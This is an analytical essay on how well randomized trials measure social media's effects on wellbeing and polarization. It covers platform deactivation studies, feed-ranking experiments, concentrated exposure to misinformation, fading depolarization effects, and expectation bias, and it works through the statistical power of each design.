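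Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarization more if a whole platform used them than they did in the trial, partly because creators would adapt. That seems plausible, but creators could also learn to write posts that a classifier scores as constructive but that are just as divisive. Testing the new rankings on a whole country or language community for a year would help settle the question. If creators there posted much the same things as before, the trials on individuals would have missed little of the effect.

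Algorithms also adapt, sometimes in unhelpful ways. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, 2026) studied a short-video platform's "sleep reminder" campaign, which was meant to reduce late-night use. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75 percent and overall use by 2.18 percent, and both increases lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo's explanation is that the campaign showed people content the algorithm would not normally have tried on them, and they liked it, so the algorithm learned to recommend more of it. This measured effect shows that a reform can backfire in ways its designers didn't foresee.

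### Trials that change only part of what people see

Even an effect on individuals can look small if the trial changes little of their social media use. If the effect is proportional to the share of viewing that changes:

measured effect = full effect × share of viewing changed × compliance

Suppose changing everything a person sees would improve an outcome by 0.10 SD. If the trial changes 30 percent of what participants see and 85 percent of them comply, the measured effect is 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.85, or about 0.026 SD. A trial needs about 15 times as many people to detect that effect as to detect 0.10 SD. Researchers sometimes correct for compliance before reporting an effect, as Allcott and colleagues did for their figure of 0.060 SD, and correcting again would adjust for it twice.

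Browser extensions are the clearest case because they can't change phone apps. Stray and colleagues recruited people who said they did at least 30 percent of their social media use on a desktop computer. If the true share was 30 percent for everyone, the measured 0.027 SD fall in polarization would correspond to 0.09 SD for a change that also covered phones. At 50 percent, it would be 0.054 SD. But the uncertainty grows by the same factor. At 30 percent, the confidence interval would run from about 0.17 SD to just above zero, so the larger estimate is not stronger evidence of an effect.

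The correction is harder to justify for trials in which people leave a single platform. Instagram users in the 2020 control group spent about a fifth of their social media time on Instagram. Dividing the 0.041 SD gain by one fifth suggests that leaving all social media would produce a gain of about 0.2 SD. This assumes that every app is equally harmful per minute. If that were true, people in the trial would not have felt better after merely moving to other apps.

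Allcott and Gentzkow say that restricting more apps could have had larger effects. The Indonesian trial partly tests this, because it blocked social media in general. People who left social media individually gained about 0.05 SD, no more than people who left only Facebook in 2020. But the margin of error was about 0.14 SD, so a much bigger benefit is still possible.

The 2020 control group's week off could also have made the effect look smaller, but only if its benefits lasted into the four weeks the survey asked about. If six weeks away improved mood by 0.08 SD and one week away still helped by 0.02 SD a month later, the measured effect would be 0.06 SD. Nobody has measured this carryover. A third group that stayed on the platform throughout would have shown whether it exists.

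The extensions used in these trials changed only part of what people saw. Scaling up the measured effect to correct for this assumes that effects grow in proportion to exposure, which is untested. Researchers could test it by changing a randomly chosen 25, 50 or 100 percent of what each person sees. If the effect didn't grow with the share changed, the correction would be wrong. The 2020 deactivation trials give some reason to doubt the assumption, since heavy users didn't gain detectably more than light users.

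### Small averages and serious harm to a few

A trial can estimate the average effect correctly and still give the wrong impression of who is harmed. If Instagram harms 5 percent of its users by 0.8 SD and doesn't affect the rest, the average harm is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 SD, almost exactly what the 2020 trial found. A harm of 0.8 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile of wellbeing to about the 21st. The average would be the same if Instagram harmed everyone by an unnoticeable 0.04 SD, or if it harmed 10 percent of users by 0.8 SD and slightly helped the other 90 percent.

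The spread of people's scores doesn't easily distinguish these cases. Serious harm to 5 percent of users would increase the overall standard deviation by only about 1.5 percent. That is smaller than the margin of error on the comparison, which is roughly 2.5 percent even with the Instagram trial's 15,585 participants.

The best evidence would be a trait that identifies the vulnerable people in advance. Researchers would need to measure the trait before the trial, register their prediction, test whether the effect of leaving differs between people with and without the trait, and replicate that difference in a second sample. The trait wouldn't need to identify the 5 percent exactly. If it picked out a tenth of users that included everyone harmed, that tenth would gain 0.4 SD on average from leaving. With about 1,560 such people in the Instagram trial, the margin of error would be around 0.11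 SD, so the effect would be easy to detect.

The 2020 results are therefore evidence against harm concentrated in any group defined by the traits the team examined, at least among adults willing to deactivate for the money offered. Women aged 18 to 24 had the largest subgroup gain, 0.111 SD. That average could reflect serious harm (0.8 SD) to about one in seven of them, or slight harm to most. If a small group of users like the participants is badly harmed, something other than age, gender, heavy use or low mood must set them apart.

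In Harvard Gazette's *Social media detox boosts mental health, but nuances stand out* (2025), John Torous, who worked on the one-week detox study of young adults, describes "wildly different reactions" among its participants. But the study had no control group, so we can't tell whether people reacted differently to the detox or had better or worse weeks for other reasons.

The average effects are consistent with harm concentrated in a few users, but this has not yet been demonstrated. Repeated trials on the same people could test for it without knowing beforehand which trait identifies those users. Each person would leave and return to social media several times, in a random order. If the same few people felt much better every time they left, the harm would be real and concentrated. If the people who improved most in one round were no more likely than others to improve in the next, there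 would be no stable group of badly harmed users hidden in the average.

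## Why the predictions may overstate the harm

The effects in these trials may be small because the harm is small. Critics of engagement optimization may have overestimated how many people see harmful posts or how easily posts change minds, and they may have overlooked the good that feeds do. Even the small gains from leaving a platform could arise partly because people expected to feel better.

### How many people see the worst content

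In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue that public debate exaggerates exposure to false and extremist content. Their review mostly covers the US and Western Europe and leaves out wellbeing, so it can't explain small effects on mood.

Content that reaches many people can still be a tiny share of what they see. Posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, but made up only about one in 25,000 of the posts Americans saw in their news feeds.

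A small share of users accounts for most of the exposure to extremist channels and dubious websites. In the second half of 2020, 6.3 percent of YouTube users accounted for 79.8 percent of exposure to extremist channels. Around the 2016 election, 1 percent of Twitter users accounted for 80 percent of exposure to links from dubious websites. The average user in that 1 percent therefore saw about 400 times as many such links as the average user outside it.

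If removing the dubious links improved some outcome by 0.5 SD for the top 1 percent of users and did nothing for everyone else, the average effect would be 0.005 SD, too small for any of the trials to detect. Concentrated exposure is therefore a good reason to doubt that such content sways the public at large, but the content could still harm the few people who see most of it. Budak and colleagues want platforms and researchers to focus on the heaviest consumers, where they think the risk is greatest.

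They also argue that these people mostly seek the content out. Americans who watched extremist YouTube channels were more likely to have already expressed high levels of racial resentment and hostile sexism. Only 0.4 percent of YouTube's recommendations led to extremist channels, and 41 percent of views of far-right videos came from links on other sites. Another 36 percent came directly after a different YouTube video, so recommendations may have contributed to some of those. Some ShareChat users also seemed to look for toxic posts after they lost their personalized feed.

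People also don't always believe the false stories they see. *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform* estimates that 37 false or misleading articles produced 16.5 million potential exposures on Twitter, but only about 35 percent of these were to people inclined to believe the article. The 102 true articles produced 492 million potential exposures, 76 percent of them to people inclined to believe the article.

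### Replies and newer evidence

The evidence on algorithms supports this view less. Budak and colleagues rely partly on Meta's chronological-feed experiment, but Bagchi and colleagues say the Budak review drew too broad a conclusion from it, given Meta's emergency measures. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports newer data from X, where the ranked feed amplified toxic content by 39.2 percent and polarizing content by 32.3 percent. The feed also showed left-leaning users 22.3 percent more right-leaning content, which is hard to explain if the algorithm only gives people more of what they already like.

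Such audits measure what an algorithm recommends, but people may ignore those recommendations. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) describes earlier research on an "amplification paradox", in which audits suggest that recommendations promote extreme content but real users rarely watch it unless it fits their preferences.

Estimates of how common harmful content is also depend on how it is defined. Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* that misinformation is not negligible under reasonably inclusive definitions and that it affects important beliefs and behavior. The COVID vaccine research described in CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* supports both sides. As Budak and colleagues would expect, posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false had little overall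 effect. They were more persuasive per view, but few people saw them, and they lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user. Misleading, unflagged posts that cast doubt on the vaccine, such as a story about a healthy young person who died after getting it, reached more people and lowered intentions by an estimated 2.28 points.

*Misinformation is a symptom*, a commentary on Ecker and colleagues' paper, argues that mistrust and polarization make people receptive to misinformation. That may explain who believes it, but seeing it could still make those people's views worse.

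In Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), fact-checkers found false or misleading claims in about 25 percent of TikTok posts on subjects such as health, migration and the war in Ukraine, weighted by views. That share is not directly comparable with the much lower figures Budak and colleagues cite, because the sample left out posts on other subjects and half of the search terms were ambiguous or typical of misinformation. If posts like those sampled made up a tenth of someone's feed, the false or misleading ones would be 2.5 percent of what they saw.

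The concentration argument is strongest for fabricated news and extremist channels. It applies much less to flattering photos of friends or to ordinary partisan hostility, which made up about 11 percent of what participants saw in the 2024 experiments on X. Stray and colleagues note that removing rare content may have little effect because most users never see it, which is one reason they tried adding constructive posts.

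### Opinions are hard to change

Posts are also only one influence on people's politics, alongside others such as family, television and party leaders. Even campaigns that set out to persuade voters rarely succeed. Kalla and Broockman (2017) analyzed 49 field experiments and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections is zero. It would be surprising if a ranking algorithm that isn't designed to persuade anyone had a much larger effect in a few weeks.

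*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim that YouTube's recommendations radicalize viewers. It reports four experiments with a total of 8,883 Americans, who used a site that looked like YouTube and showed real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three experiments, people watched a starting video and then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five in total. For a randomly chosen group, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched. Everyone else got two from each side. Participants gave their opinions roughly a week before the session and again right after it. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

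With slanted recommendations, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. But their opinions hardly moved. The experiments could reliably detect changes as small as 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and almost none of the estimated changes in opinion was statistically significant.

The two exceptions were both in a minimum-wage experiment with YouGov participants. Slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 further to the right, and they moved moderates who started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. A shift of 0.05 equals one person in five moving up one step on every five-point question. Both results remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests, so recommendations may change some opinions even in a single session.

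The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", in which each video is more extreme than the last. People who watched increasingly extreme videos about the minimum wage ended up with much the same opinions as people who watched videos whose level of extremity stayed the same.

These results are evidence against the idea that recommendations quickly radicalize ordinary viewers. They are weaker evidence about YouTube's total influence, partly because the slanted recommendations were a mild treatment. Each person made four choices, so a change of 6 to 12 percentage points is about a quarter to half of one video per person. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge they can't rule out effects from years of viewing, or on a small group of susceptible people.

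### How long changes in hostility last

In *Why Depolarization is Hard*, Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2025) pooled 77 treatments from 25 studies that tried to reduce animosity between Democrats and Republicans, for example by correcting false beliefs about the other party. On average, the treatments reduced it by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. The experiments that removed or added hostile posts on X changed warmth towards the other party by 2.1 and 2.5 points, a bit under half as much. The feed effects seem respectable by this standard, and a prediction of 20 points would have been too high.

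The improvement from these treatments also fades quickly, with three quarters gone within a week and nearly all of it within two, according to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025). In two more experiments, with about 3,500 and more than 5,000 people, Holliday and colleagues found no evidence that combining or repeating treatments made the effects substantially larger or longer-lasting.

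If changes caused by feeds fade equally fast, their effects can't accumulate much over years of use. If only a quarter of any change remained after a week, the total effect of daily use would reach 94 percent of its maximum within two weeks, so a trial lasting a few weeks would capture almost all of it.

The fast fading of these treatments' effects seriously challenges the argument that harm builds up unseen over many years. But after treatment, people went back to their usual politicians, news and feeds, any of which could have made them hostile again. Sean Westwood, a co-author, blames political and media systems that reward outrage. If feeds add to that pressure, they partly cause the fading. Researchers could test this by giving the same treatment to people who have left social media and people who haven't, and checking whether the effect lasts longer among those who left.

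### Benefits that offset the harm

A deactivation experiment measures the harm a platform does minus the good. Suppose leaving Facebook improves mood by 0.14 SD because people stop comparing themselves with others, but lowers it by 0.05 SD because they lose touch with friends and by 0.03 SD because they lose a source of entertainment. The measured gain will be 0.06 SD. It would be the same if Facebook did 0.06 SD of harm and no good.

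Facebook clearly has some benefits, since people who left it knew less about the news and most users wanted to be paid to leave. Even unpleasant posts may have some value, if the finding that hiding toxic posts worsened mental health holds up.

The net figure of 0.06 SD is the right one for judging whether Facebook makes its users unhappier overall, however many harmful mechanisms someone can list. It is much less informative about whether a better feed could keep the benefits and remove the harm, which feed-change experiments test more directly. So far these experiments give little sign that hostile posts do large hidden harm to mood, since the Prosocial Ranking Challenge excluded an average gain in wellbeing of more than about 0.03 SD. However, none of its algorithms specifically targeted social comparison.

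### Expecting to feel better

Deactivation experiments can't be blinded, because participants know whether they have left Facebook, and many people have heard that social media is bad for them. Expecting to feel better could improve their mood, as a placebo can, or it could just change how they answer the survey.

Participants' expectations could produce the measured effects by changing only a few answers. In the 2020 deactivation trials, the average gain was equivalent to 3.8 percent of people moving up one answer option. A gain of that size would appear if one person in 26 answered "often" instead of "sometimes" because they thought a break should have made them happier.

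A few results hint that expectations influence how people remember the past few weeks. In both the 2018 Facebook trial and the uncontrolled detox study of young adults, people reported feeling better at the end, but their answers along the way did not improve significantly. In the experiments on X, where most people noticed no effect of the browser extension, emotions changed in the moment but not in the later survey. These results come from only three projects, which asked different questions.

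Selective dropout can also inflate an effect. In the 2020 Facebook experiment, two more people in every 100 finished the survey in the group that left the platform than in the comparison group. If those extra two were 1.5 SD happier than everyone else, they would raise their group's average by about 0.03 SD, half of the measured effect. That assumption is extreme, and the estimate stayed above zero even in the team's worst case.

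The table compares what participants knew in the main kinds of trial.

| Trial | What participants knew | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving Facebook or Instagram | That they had left | Slightly better wellbeing |
| Daily time limits | Their own limit | Mixed, with pooled gains of about 0.2 SD in several analyses |
| X's ranked or chronological feed | Which feed to use | Some opinions shifted when the algorithm was switched on; no measurable effect on wellbeing |
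| Meta's 2020 feed changes | That their feed might change, but not how | No significant effect on polarization |
| Random posts on ShareChat | Nothing about an experiment | No detectable effect on political attitudes |
| Hostile posts on X | That they had an extension, though 74 percent noticed no effect | Small changes in warmth towards the other party |
| Prosocial Ranking Challenge | That they had an extension, but not which ranking | Slightly less polarization; no change in wellbeing |

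Stray and colleagues explicitly describe their participants as blinded. Some of Meta's participants could have noticed that their posts were in chronological order.

The clearest gains in wellbeing come from trials in which people knew what had changed. But those people also quit a platform or used it less, while people in the blinded trials kept using their feeds, so we can't tell whether the gains came from knowing about the change or from using social media less.

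Participants' expectations can't explain all the results. People who switched off X's algorithm knew they had done so, yet they didn't report feeling measurably better. Bosnians who left Facebook became less positive about other ethnic groups, which nobody had predicted. The fall in news knowledge was measured with factual quizzes, and hoping to do well doesn't raise a quiz score. Most importantly, the students surveyed as Facebook spread across US colleges weren't in a trial, and their mental health worsened by about as much as trial participants' mental health later improved when they left Facebook.

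### Could any result count against the theory?

Spillovers between people are a legitimate reason to think that experiments on individual users miss some harm. But unless the size of the spillovers is specified, the theory that the platform is harmful can fit any result, so no result supports it. Feeling better after leaving could be taken to mean that the platform was harming people, feeling the same that their friends' use is still harming them, and feeling worse that they are suffering because everyone else stayed.

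Budak and colleagues call questions about social media's total effect on society "probably unanswerable", like the same questions about television. If they are right, no one can confidently claim that the total effect is large or that it is small. Narrower claims about schools or towns can still be tested, as long as they include a number.

Larger claimed community effects can be tested with fewer schools. For example, a critic might claim that a whole school leaving social media has five times the effect of one person leaving. With an individual effect of 0.06 SD, the predicted gain would be 0.30 SD. Detecting a gain of 0.085 SD takes about 110 schools, but detecting 0.30 SD would take only about 9 (110 × (0.085 ÷ 0.30)²), plus a few more because estimates from so few schools are less reliable.

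A trial with 110 schools would have a margin of error of about 0.06 SD. If it found a gain of 0.05 SD, the critic's prediction would be wrong. The critic would also have to say beforehand how long the schools must stay off social media. Otherwise, they could always say that the trial was too short.

Skeptics need to make predictions too, because they can attribute any gain to participants' expectations, just as any null result can be attributed to spillovers. If expectations account for the whole 0.06 SD gain, people who expect no benefit from leaving should get none. Researchers could check this by asking participants what they expect before assigning them to a group.
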